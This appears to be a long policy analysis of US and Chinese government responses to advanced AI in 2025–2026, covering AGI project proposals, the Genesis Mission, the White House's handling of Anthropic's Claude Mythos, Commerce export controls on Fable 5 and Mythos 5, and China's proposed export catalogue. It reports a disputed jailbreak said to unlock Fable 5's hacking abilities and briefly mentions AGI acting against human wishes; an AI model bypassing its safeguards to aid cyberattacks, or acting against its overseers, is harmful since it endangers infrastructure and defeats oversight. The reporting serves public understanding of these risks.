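"Situational Awareness" is partly a warning and partly a technical estimate, but nobody can check its estimate the way the MAUD Committee checked Frisch and Peierls's. Physicists could measure how uranium behaves before anyone built a factory, whereas the main way to learn whether much larger models will amount to AGI is to train them. No one had demonstrated AGI by late 2026, and Claude Mythos had shown only the narrower skill of finding software flaws.

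### How far the comparison holds

The Manhattan Project was kept secret from the press, most of Congress and most of its own workers, but the Soviet Union knew about it. AI research would be much harder to hide, since thousands of people at competing companies already know how to train frontier models. Aschenbrenner thought the existing secrecy was hopeless. In June 2024 he predicted that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

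Moving AGI development into a government compound would not quickly make it secure. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, and data centres use Chinese components. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a project might work, a national project built with today's supply chains could contain Chinese sabotage devices from the start. Making the parts in the United States would take years.

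Ownership is another difference. In 1942 there was no atomic bomb industry for the government to take over. The army hired firms such as DuPont to build and run plants that the government owned. In 2026 private companies own the models and employ the people who know how to make them. Researchers who dislike government secrecy can resign, and many have enough money not to need another job.

Cost was once the best argument for a state project but is now one of the weakest. Aschenbrenner calculated that the Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its most expensive year. The same share today would be somewhat over $100 billion. OpenAI alone raised $122 billion in March 2026, so private investors can already pay on that scale.

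Companies pay to develop AI because they can sell the models to banks, hospitals and programmers, and that income helps to finance the next model. The atomic bomb had only one possible buyer. If the government kept the best model for itself, it would have to replace the lost income. A DX rating would also cause problems for everyone else who needs chips, because the project's orders would take priority over theirs.

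The Manhattan Project's physicists also knew when they had succeeded, because on 16 July 1945 they exploded a device in the New Mexico desert and nobody present doubted the result. Congress would need an agreed test for AGI to know when to stop funding a project to build it. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains", which would also surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". This is a much harder standard than the usual one. A project could produce a system that transformed warfare and still be years from meeting it, because the system was poor at one kind of reasoning. Under a looser definition, a contractor could claim success with an impressive chatbot.

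### Objections to a race, and the replies

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence, that it would let one country dominate the others, is also a reason not to race. If this is true and governments know it, China would have a strong reason to stop an American project before it finished, by force if necessary. The United States would also have to control a system it had built in a hurry. Even if it managed that, the few people in charge would hold more power than elections or courts could check. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would be better off if neither built superintelligence, as long as each could verify that the other was holding back.

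Aschenbrenner answers that a country can slow down to make its system safe only if it has a comfortable lead. He also doubts that restraint would be stable, because a country that broke the agreement could gain a decisive advantage. This is a serious difficulty, since a file of model weights is much easier to hide than a missile. But his argument depends on a large and secure lead, and he thinks American secrets are leaking. Katzke and Futerman's objection works only against people who expect a decisive advantage. Someone who expects AGI to strengthen the economy gradually has less reason to fear an attack, though also much less reason to want a Manhattan Project.

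Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reach a similar conclusion from a more hawkish position in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed Scale AI, a company with defence contracts. All three want the United States to compete, but they think a bid for a monopoly on superintelligence would invite sabotage, from cyberattacks on the project to strikes on its data centres. China can sabotage private data centres too, and the army would guard them better, as a supporter of the project could point out. But a government that publicly announces a race to AGI also reveals to its rival what the data centres are for, which gives the rival more reason to attack them.

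Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, which does research for the US military, take a third view in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). They regard AGI as plausible but uncertain. A sudden "wonder weapon" is only one of their five problems. AGI might also shift economic and military power slowly, help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, act on its own against human wishes, or make countries so nervous that they start a war. Steps against one problem can worsen another. For example, a crash programme might produce the wonder weapon but also make a nervous rival more likely to attack. Mitre and Predd also point out that in 1939 physicists could see a technical path to the atomic bomb, whereas nobody can yet say what the equivalent AI weapon would be.

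Their approach is less exciting than a race or a ban, but it suits a government that is unsure what the future holds, because officials can improve security at the laboratories, test models and prepare for accidents without first deciding whether AGI will arrive in 2027.

### Private construction with federal help

Congress did not fund the commission's programme. On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle as they announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. The companies and their investors were to provide the money, and Trump offered to help them get electricity.

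In July 2025 the White House made this approach policy in America's AI Action Plan. The plan called for faster permits for data centres, federal land to build them on, fewer regulations and more exports of American AI. It also directed the Commerce Department to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The plan described AI development as a race, but left the development to companies.

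### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025, is the American programme that officials most often compare to the Manhattan Project. Trump put it under the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories grew out of the original project. The department is to connect its supercomputers, experimental equipment and scientific data with AI systems on a single platform. Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) reports that the programme aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

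The department chose 26 problems for researchers to work on, including fusion power, nuclear reactors, critical minerals and the electricity grid, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Unveils 26 S&T AI Challenges Under Genesis Mission*. Building AGI is not the mission's purpose. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, complained in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that people focus too much on the AI and forget that it is "for science, for engineering".

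Some of Gil's ambitions do come close to AGI. He wants AI systems to carry out the whole scientific method, from forming a hypothesis to designing the experiment and analysing the results, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). But the government is mainly a customer with unusually good data, because the department depends on private partners, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, for much of the technology.

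The executive order gave the department 270 days to show that the platform worked on at least one problem, according to the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*. The deadline was 21 August 2026. On 22 July, after several delays, the department showed a demonstration video in a hotel ballroom, and about 278 research teams were to get access, FedScoop (2026) reported from the event. The video is weak evidence that the platform works. By October the department had selected 297 projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

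The mission's finances are easy to misread because officials add together different kinds of things. Most of the figures below come from FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Those for the October awards come from Graham (2026), *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*.

| Amount | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Over $5 billion | Commitments from about 15 federal agencies |
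| $2.5 billion | Industry commitments, in computing time, access to models and other support |
| $1.2 billion | White House request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in 2027, which both chambers of Congress rejected |
| $467.8 million | Ceiling for Genesis-related work in a Senate draft for 2027 |
| $159 million | Second-phase project awards in October 2026 |

Even the Senate's ceiling is less than 0.5 per cent of what a programme on the Manhattan Project's scale would cost in a year. Gil told FedScoop that funding limits what the mission can do. He has also had to deny reports that his office was diverting money from other research to pay for it, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Congress, which funded the Manhattan Project without knowing its purpose, knows what the Genesis Mission is for but has so far declined to fund it fully.

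### Whether the state should own the laboratories

Aschenbrenner's question about who should control the most powerful models returned in 2026 as a debate about nationalisation. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Adam Thierer had already argued the opposite in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He observes that every revolution in information technology has produced calls for the state to manage or own it, always in the name of safety, jobs or sharing the wealth.

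The history Thierer describes is a good reason to distrust such calls, but it doesn't address Ackerman's view that AI is closer to a nuclear weapon than to the telephone. The problem with Ackerman's position is that public ownership would transfer the models from a few executives to whoever controls the executive branch, which is one of the dangers Katzke and Futerman warn about.

The heads of the laboratories have asked for more state involvement, but not for nationalisation. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both want federal rules for the most powerful models. According to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026), Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, says they selfishly want the government to take over their legal liabilities, such as copyright claims, and rescue their finances. Karp is not a neutral judge, since he sells software to the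 same government.

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can already make companies put government orders first. The act is the main legal basis for the DX rating that the commission wanted. Early in 2026, during a contract dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke it. A president could therefore start an AGI project without buying any companies, although Congress would still have to fund it.

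Trump firmly rejected nationalising the frontier laboratories in an interview with Time, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. But when asked about taking shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). The government had bought 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. In July 2026 Altman reportedly discussed offering the government 5 per cent of OpenAI and suggested that other leading AI companies contribute similar stakes to a public fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*.

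Altman's fund would give the public a share of the profits, but it would not by itself let officials decide what OpenAI trains or when it stops. Beijing's small stake in DeepSeek does not by itself give officials that power either.

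## The White House and Claude Mythos, April to July 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market within hours, although the government owned no part of the company. The administration had started from the opposite position. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order requiring AI developers to share safety test results with the government. A month later Vance gave the Paris speech, in which he scorned hand-wringing about safety and suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might only want to crush future competitors. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, many Trump officials at the time believed that people greatly overstated what AI could do. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI until March 2026, spoke of a "doomer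 industrial complex" that spread fear to get the rules it wanted.

Anthropic had asked for federal rules more than its competitors had, and by the spring of 2026 it was also fighting the government in court. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth responded by trying to declare the company a "supply chain risk", and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. A federal judge blocked Trump's directive in March (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). A few weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had a model too dangerous to sell openly, and officials had to decide whether to believe the company.

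### What Mythos could do

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 and said that it surpassed human experts at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company said that Mythos could, if a user told it to, find and exploit "zero-days", flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about, in every major operating system and web browser. Defenders can use the same skill, but repairs are slow, because the maker has to write a patch and then every hospital, bank and water company using the software has to install it. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to selected companies and organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before attackers had similar tools.

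Some industry experts suspected a marketing ploy. The best independent evidence came from Britain's AI Security Institute, which called Mythos a "step up" over earlier models and found that it could exploit systems with "weak security posture". This finding was narrower than Anthropic's claim. Sacks, a frequent critic of Anthropic, also thought the danger of cyberattacks was "more on the real side". He reasoned that as models get better at writing code, they also get better at finding mistakes in it.

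Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, expected other companies to have similar systems within a few months, and Chinese developers to publish open-weight ones a year or eighteen months later. If he was right, holding Mythos back could only allow time for repairs. The first part of his forecast soon came true. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and by the British institute.

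### How the alarm reached senior officials

Some officials had known about Mythos since February, according to an unnamed official cited in The Daily Beast's *Rift Emerges Inside White House Over AI Regulation*. Vice President Vance became involved around the beginning of April. After a White House briefing on the newest models, he held a call with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. He told them that small-town banks, hospitals and water plants could face attacks that local governments were not equipped to handle. Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross also joined the call. The account of Vance's involvement comes from people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, whose report is reproduced in Sarkari Forms' *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*.

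A CNBC report, copied in Awesome Capital's *Axios* (2026), describes what seems to be the same call and dates it to a week before Anthropic introduced Mythos. If that is right, Vance reacted to private information before any public alarm.

Bessent worried most about the financial system. In April he and Jerome Powell, then head of the US central bank, called an urgent meeting with leading American bankers to discuss how Mythos could harm their banks. He also raised his concerns with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who did not usually deal with AI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that she was receptive and helped reopen contact with Anthropic.

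On 17 April Wiles and Bessent met Dario Amodei at the White House. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that, according to a Trump adviser, Wiles was there to hear Amodei out and decide how much of the story was nonsense. Both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon dispute out of their other dealings, and both called the meeting productive. One official said that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's technology. Another complained that the company was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government". When reporters asked Trump about the meeting, he replied "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). The vice president, the treasury secretary and the chief of staff were therefore paying attention to Mythos, but the president was probably not yet paying it much.

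The administration also began to control Mythos informally by asking Anthropic not to give it to more companies. Kahn calls this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model. He points out that officials did not look as closely at OpenAI, which was giving GPT-5.5 to a wider group of partners.

### Bessent, Cairncross and the quarrel over who should lead

By early May Cairncross's office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test the safety of AI models before federal, state and local governments used them. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* cites one source who said this work had begun before Mythos. It also notes that many of the ideas under discussion had been in the Biden order that Trump revoked. This fits Kingdon's observation that a crisis leads to action when somebody already has a proposal ready.

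The White House had chosen Cairncross to lead its response to Mythos, and other officials resented how tightly he controlled it. Bessent thought he was too slow to protect banks and critical infrastructure. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026), in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, attribute this to anonymous senior officials. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved.

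Commerce and the intelligence agencies had a separate dispute about who should test models. Commerce already had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models that companies share voluntarily. But its experts may not have access to classified information or to the security agencies' knowledge of advanced hacking.

The most public disagreement was about licensing. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the planned review of AI models to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new drugs. Wiles rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

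Press accounts often describe two camps, with Bessent and the security officials on one side and Sacks and the technology investors on the other. The division was real, but some offices had people in both camps. Some of Hassett's own officials at the National Economic Council were allies of the investors, and so were some of Vance's staff, even though Vance had raised the alarm himself.

Trump's supporters were split too. Days before he was due to sign an executive order, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies urged him to require testing and approval of powerful models. In a poll of Republican voters, 87 per cent wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, released the poll, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

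### The signing that Trump cancelled on 21 May

Most of the draft order dealt with the government's own defences against cyberattacks. The disputed part was a voluntary system under which developers could give the government up to 90 days with their most powerful models before releasing them. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, an article on the legal website Lawfare, call this about as modest as a serious response could be. They acknowledge that a company that took part would release its models later than one that didn't, and that the testers might not keep up. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which opposes heavy regulation, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. With a 90-day window, testers could have had all six to test at once.

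The White House invited the heads of the leading companies to a ceremony on Thursday 21 May. Trump called it off about three hours before it was due, when some of them were already on their way. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Sacks had called Trump that morning without telling White House staff. Earlier in the week, Cairncross and two other officials had briefed Sacks on the draft, and he had said he could accept it, although he wanted a shorter window. Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, which draws on the Washington Post, reports what Sacks argued to Trump and how the officials replied.

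Sacks argued that a voluntary review would become mandatory in practice, because no company would dare release a model without the government's approval. He also feared that companies would have to submit even small updates, which would slow them down and help China. Officials answered that the review covered only frontier models and that minor updates would be exempt. Some added that without a review, China could use newly released American models to attack the United States.

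Sacks also warned that a later president could make the process much stricter. The officials replied that Trump's order would not bind a later president anyway. Their argument was stronger. Trump's treatment of Biden's order shows how easily a president can discard a predecessor's order, and a president who wanted compulsory reviews could try to impose them even if no voluntary scheme existed.

Other technology executives may have helped change Trump's mind, but this is less certain. The Washington Post and Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had helped persuade him not to sign. Musk denied it and wrote that the president "only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an Agence France-Presse report. Anthropic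 and OpenAI had both indicated that they supported the voluntary review, so the industry was not united against the order.

The calls may also have mattered less than Trump's own opinions. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the main reason for the delay was that he "just hates regulation".

Frazier and Rozenshtein warned on 26 May that without an order, officials would still get access to AI companies' models, but would do so through private channels and set new terms each time, an arrangement that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had called "opaque and essentially lawless". If a dangerous model then appeared, they wrote, the White House would improvise under pressure and probably go too far.

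### The order of 2 June

Trump signed the order on 2 June, without a ceremony. The main change was a shorter window, cut from 90 days to 30. Companies had reportedly asked for 14. Sacks then dropped his opposition, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis by the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University.

The voluntary system applies only to "covered frontier models", which the director of the NSA identifies using a classified test of cyber skill. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, had 60 days to create the test. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days, and then help officials choose the "trusted partners" who will get it next.

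The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, not when it is released to the public. The Federal Register text sets no limit on how long those partners may have it to themselves. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a summary by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues for the law firm Skadden, describes the same two steps.

The NSA is a sensible choice for the technical work because it knows from its own operations what skilled hackers can already do. But because the test is secret, outsiders can't check where the threshold lies or whether officials apply it equally to competing companies. The test also measures only cyber skill, so the order does not prepare the government for AGI in general. It would not cover a model that could do the work of most scientists but was poor at hacking.

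In Section 3(c) of the order, Trump stated only that nothing in Section 3 authorises mandatory licensing. He did not forbid officials to impose it under another law, and elsewhere in the order he left every department's existing legal powers intact.

Ball, the senior drafter of the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, still disliked the order. Grant, in *How the Quiet Signing of New White House Exec Order Impacts AI*, quotes him as calling it a mistake that was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". This is consistent with his complaint about lawless access, since he feared both informal control and a formal system that could grow into a licence. But a government that examines dangerous models needs some rules for doing so, and the 2 June rules were about as weak as they could be.

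The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concluded that supporters of rapid AI development "still rule the roost". CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* argues that the order might change nothing, because most leading developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. It also questions why the Treasury should run the clearinghouse for software flaws when most of the government's cyber experts work elsewhere. The Brennan Center was more worried about the agencies, because the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials.

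CSIS also judged that Mythos had done very little to change the administration's approach. Ten days after the signing, that judgement no longer held.

### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In early June Anthropic released two models. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 was the restricted version. Amazon, one of the partners in Project Glasswing, then told Bessent that it was worried about the models' safety.

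The concern was a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that bypasses a model's safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises press reports that the jailbreak gave users access to the model's full hacking abilities, including finding zero-days and writing working attack code. The administration claimed that Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously.

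Anthropic described the jailbreak very differently, saying the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the model found a few minor, already known flaws in the demonstration the company reviewed, and other public models could find them too. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Neither side published the report behind the dispute, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both had reasons to slant their accounts, since officials had to justify a drastic step and Anthropic was defending its product.

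Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. He forbade the company to let any foreign national use either model without a Commerce Department licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

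This was an "is-informed" letter. Commerce usually controls exports by publishing a rule that applies to everyone, but it can privately tell one company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. Just Security, a legal website, notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The letter also affected people in the United States, because American law defines exports broadly. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a French engineer in its office, the law treats this as an export to France. Lawyers call it a "deemed export", since the engineer could take the knowledge home. Lutnick's order therefore barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the models, including some who presumably worked on them.

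By midnight Anthropic had switched both models off for everybody, saying it could not block only foreigners at such short notice. An online service usually has no reason to check its customers' nationality, and an American company that buys access may have staff from dozens of countries. Because a mistake could bring criminal penalties, a complete shutdown was the only safe way to comply.

### Whether Commerce had the power

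Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One lets Commerce place temporary controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an export will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown identifies several weaknesses in this. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The customers who lost access had sent requests to Anthropic's computers and received answers, without ever receiving a copy of the model. Commerce had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export. A bill in Congress would have given Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department did not already have it. Finally,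 the provision on military intelligence names particular countries, but Lutnick applied the licence requirement to every foreigner.

Other lawyers were divided. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog doubted that potential access to a model's answers can count as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority "plausible" but the facts "murky". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives also questioned what they called a significant new use of export controls (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

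### How the models came back

Anthropic and the government negotiated every day after the shutdown. Lutnick eased the controls in two steps.

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence required for any foreign national; Anthropic switches the model off for everyone | The same |
| 26 June | No licence required for approved organisations and their foreign staff, or for Anthropic's own foreign staff | Still restricted |
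| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted; available worldwide again from 1 July |

In his second letter, Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress" and that the safeguards were now good enough for some trusted partners. The approved partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* adds that it was not clear how Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak.

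By 30 June Anthropic had made three commitments in return for the end of the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists them, citing a letter seen by Reuters. The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for its current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. The first added little, because Anthropic had already said that it monitored Fable 5 for attacks. The second was probably more useful to officials, because it gave them a role in future releases. Lutnick warned that he could restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

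OpenAI dealt with the same officials but received no order. It showed the government what its new GPT-5.6 models could do, and the government asked it to release them first to a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed and told officials who the partners were. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the partners as government-approved. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step towards a wider release, and Sam Altman wrote that it "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

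This was close to what Sacks had predicted. A voluntary request had delayed a public release, two weeks after OpenAI had seen what could happen to a competitor. But the framework in Trump's order can't have caused the delay because it was not finished, and the threat of an export order is a better explanation.

### A response to real danger, or control without law

The administration's defenders can point out that the danger was real. British testers had confirmed much of what Anthropic said about Mythos, and even Sacks believed in the cyber risk. If a jailbreak gave the public those skills, every day of delay would have helped attackers. Congress had given officials no power to recall an AI model, so Lutnick used the law available to him. The shutdown lasted two weeks for the approved users of Mythos 5 and less than three weeks for everyone else, and the government got a say in later models.

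Sacks had argued that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. That was true in April, but by June Anthropic had put Fable 5 on general sale, and the public's protection depended on whether the model's safeguards worked. Anthropic doubted that any company could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

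Criticism of the administration is mostly about how it acted. Officials published neither their evidence nor their reasons. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. The NSA was supposed to judge which models were dangerous, but Commerce acted before the NSA had a test. The Brennan Center took the sudden shutdown as a sign that the administration might act before its own testing window ended.

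Export law was also a poor tool for the problem. It restricts access by nationality, but an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can. The controls kept Americans away from the models only because Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign. They also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to defend their networks, and complicated Europe's negotiations for access. Models that Anthropic considered equally able to find the flaws in question stayed on sale.

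The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* goes further and argues that export controls can work only at physical chokepoints, as with chips. This is right for open-weight models. But Anthropic had not released its weights, so its own computers were a chokepoint, and one letter was enough to cut off access.

Some people suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon, but the administration's allies denied this. The request to OpenAI makes retaliation alone a less likely explanation, because OpenAI had no such quarrel and still had to limit its release. Retaliation remains possible, though, since Anthropic was threatened with prosecution and OpenAI only received a request.

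On the public evidence, the government had good reason to want a way to stop dangerous releases, but it has not shown that Fable 5 was dangerous enough to justify the controls. Frazier and Rozenshtein's warning about improvisation came true within three weeks. Anthropic agrees that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that makes the process transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Only Congress can pass such a law, and without one, Lutnick could restore the controls by sending another letter.

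## Beijing's response to Mythos: export controls on Chinese AI

Anthropic does not offer its models in China, and no Chinese company was among the partners that received Mythos in April 2026. Chinese engineers and officials therefore had to judge the model mostly from Anthropic's account. On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry proposed requiring companies to get a licence before sending the country's most capable models abroad. The ministry did not mention Mythos when it explained the proposal, and Beijing had begun to worry about losing AI technology before Mythos appeared.

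### Chinese reactions to Mythos

ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* collects Chinese commentary from the first days after the announcement. Few commentators openly doubted Anthropic's claims, even though Dario Amodei's hostility to the Chinese government has earned Claude the nickname "anti-China AI". GeekPark, a technology outlet, published an article defending the decision to hold the model back. An anonymous security researcher told another outlet that Mythos mattered more because it would let unskilled people attempt serious attacks than because it gave hackers a stronger tool. The researcher thought it made sense to let large companies check their own systems first.

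Founder Park, a sister publication of GeekPark, was gloomier. Laboratories that are behind often learn from the leaders by "distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If the leaders stop selling their best models, the author argued, nobody else will be able to distil them or even find out much about how they work. This is plainly a problem for China, though the article did not name it. Chinese teams will find it much harder to do the quick copying that Tencent's Yao Shunyu had described a few months earlier if they can't see what the leaders have built.

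China-based analysts at IDC, a consulting firm, gave the clearest warning about national security. Members of Project Glasswing could use Mythos to find and repair flaws, while Chinese security companies had to search for the same flaws on their own. The analysts expected longer exposure for Chinese banks, energy companies and hospitals, which rely on open-source programs and operating systems in which Mythos had already found serious weaknesses.

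They somewhat overstated the disadvantage, because maintainers of open-source software publish their fixes for everyone, including Chinese users. But attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, and Glasswing's members can prepare before the fix is published.

Much less is known about what Chinese officials thought. Bloomberg reported that they were anxious about Mythos. That is plausible, but the report is weaker evidence than a public statement or a decision. The minister of state security publicly called for a system to control AI risks, but only in September, after several other AI incidents.

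### From the Manus deal to Xi's speech in Shanghai

In December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents. China's Commerce Ministry reviewed the deal. According to ChinaTalk (2026), the state planning body then led a security review that resulted in the deal's reversal, even though Manus had already moved to Singapore.

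Officials had stopped the Manus deal with their powers over investment, which are useful when a foreigner buys a company but less so when a Chinese-owned lab sells a copy of its model to a foreign customer. Controlling such sales requires an export rule.

In July 2026 the press reported that officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about overseas access to their models. Leaders of Chinese laboratories said that summer that nobody had pressed them to stop publishing weights. Both accounts may be true, since officials can ask companies about a possible rule without telling them to change anything. The Commerce Ministry later partly confirmed the press reports when it told reporters that it had listened to the main companies' suggestions before publishing its proposal (full text reproduced by IT之家).

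At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, while these talks were reportedly under way, Xi Jinping praised openness and asked that AI remain under human control. These goals are hard to combine because nobody can recall published weights. In October the Commerce Ministry justified its proposal by promising, in the same answer, to keep AI under human control and to encourage open-source development.

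### What Announcement 48 covers

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies whose export it controls. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains that the catalogue has a short list of prohibited technologies, which nobody may export, and a much longer list of restricted ones, which require an export licence. In July 2025 the government added methods for making lithium-ion batteries. CSET took this as a sign that the government was confident China led the world in this technology.

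On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, which proposes 40 more entries. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 concern solar power and five concern biomedicine. Six of the AI entries would be bans and 17 would require licences, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The table simplifies a longer summary in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin. Most entries also set technical thresholds.

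| Subject | Proposed ban | Proposed licence |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service | Models trained on "important data" and offered as a service; core technology of very large or highly ranked models |
| Agents | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Technology for planning tasks, using tools and coordinating several agents |
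| Hacking | AI that writes malicious code and changes it to escape detection | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws |
| Chips and clusters | None | Some designs for AI chips and memory; methods for running more than 10,000 AI chips together |
| Media and language | Some systems for checking whether content is genuine | Detection of AI-made media; voice recognition; translation of Chinese and minority languages |

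The entry on finding software flaws is the ministry's closest to a direct response, because that skill made Mythos famous. The ministry proposed a licence instead of a ban, probably because defenders need the same skill. Other entries, such as those on memory chips and minority languages, have nothing to do with Mythos.

"Core technology" includes a finished model's weights, important copies of the model saved during training, its source code, its design, and methods for making training or inference faster. A laboratory might therefore need a licence even if it shared only its training methods with a foreign partner.

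### The tests of size and rank

A model's core technology would need an export licence if the model passes any one of three tests.

The first test is training with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. President Biden used the same figure in his 2023 executive order, and it is ten times the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. ChinaTalk, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, reports that no released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October 2026. The largest had used about a fifth of that amount.

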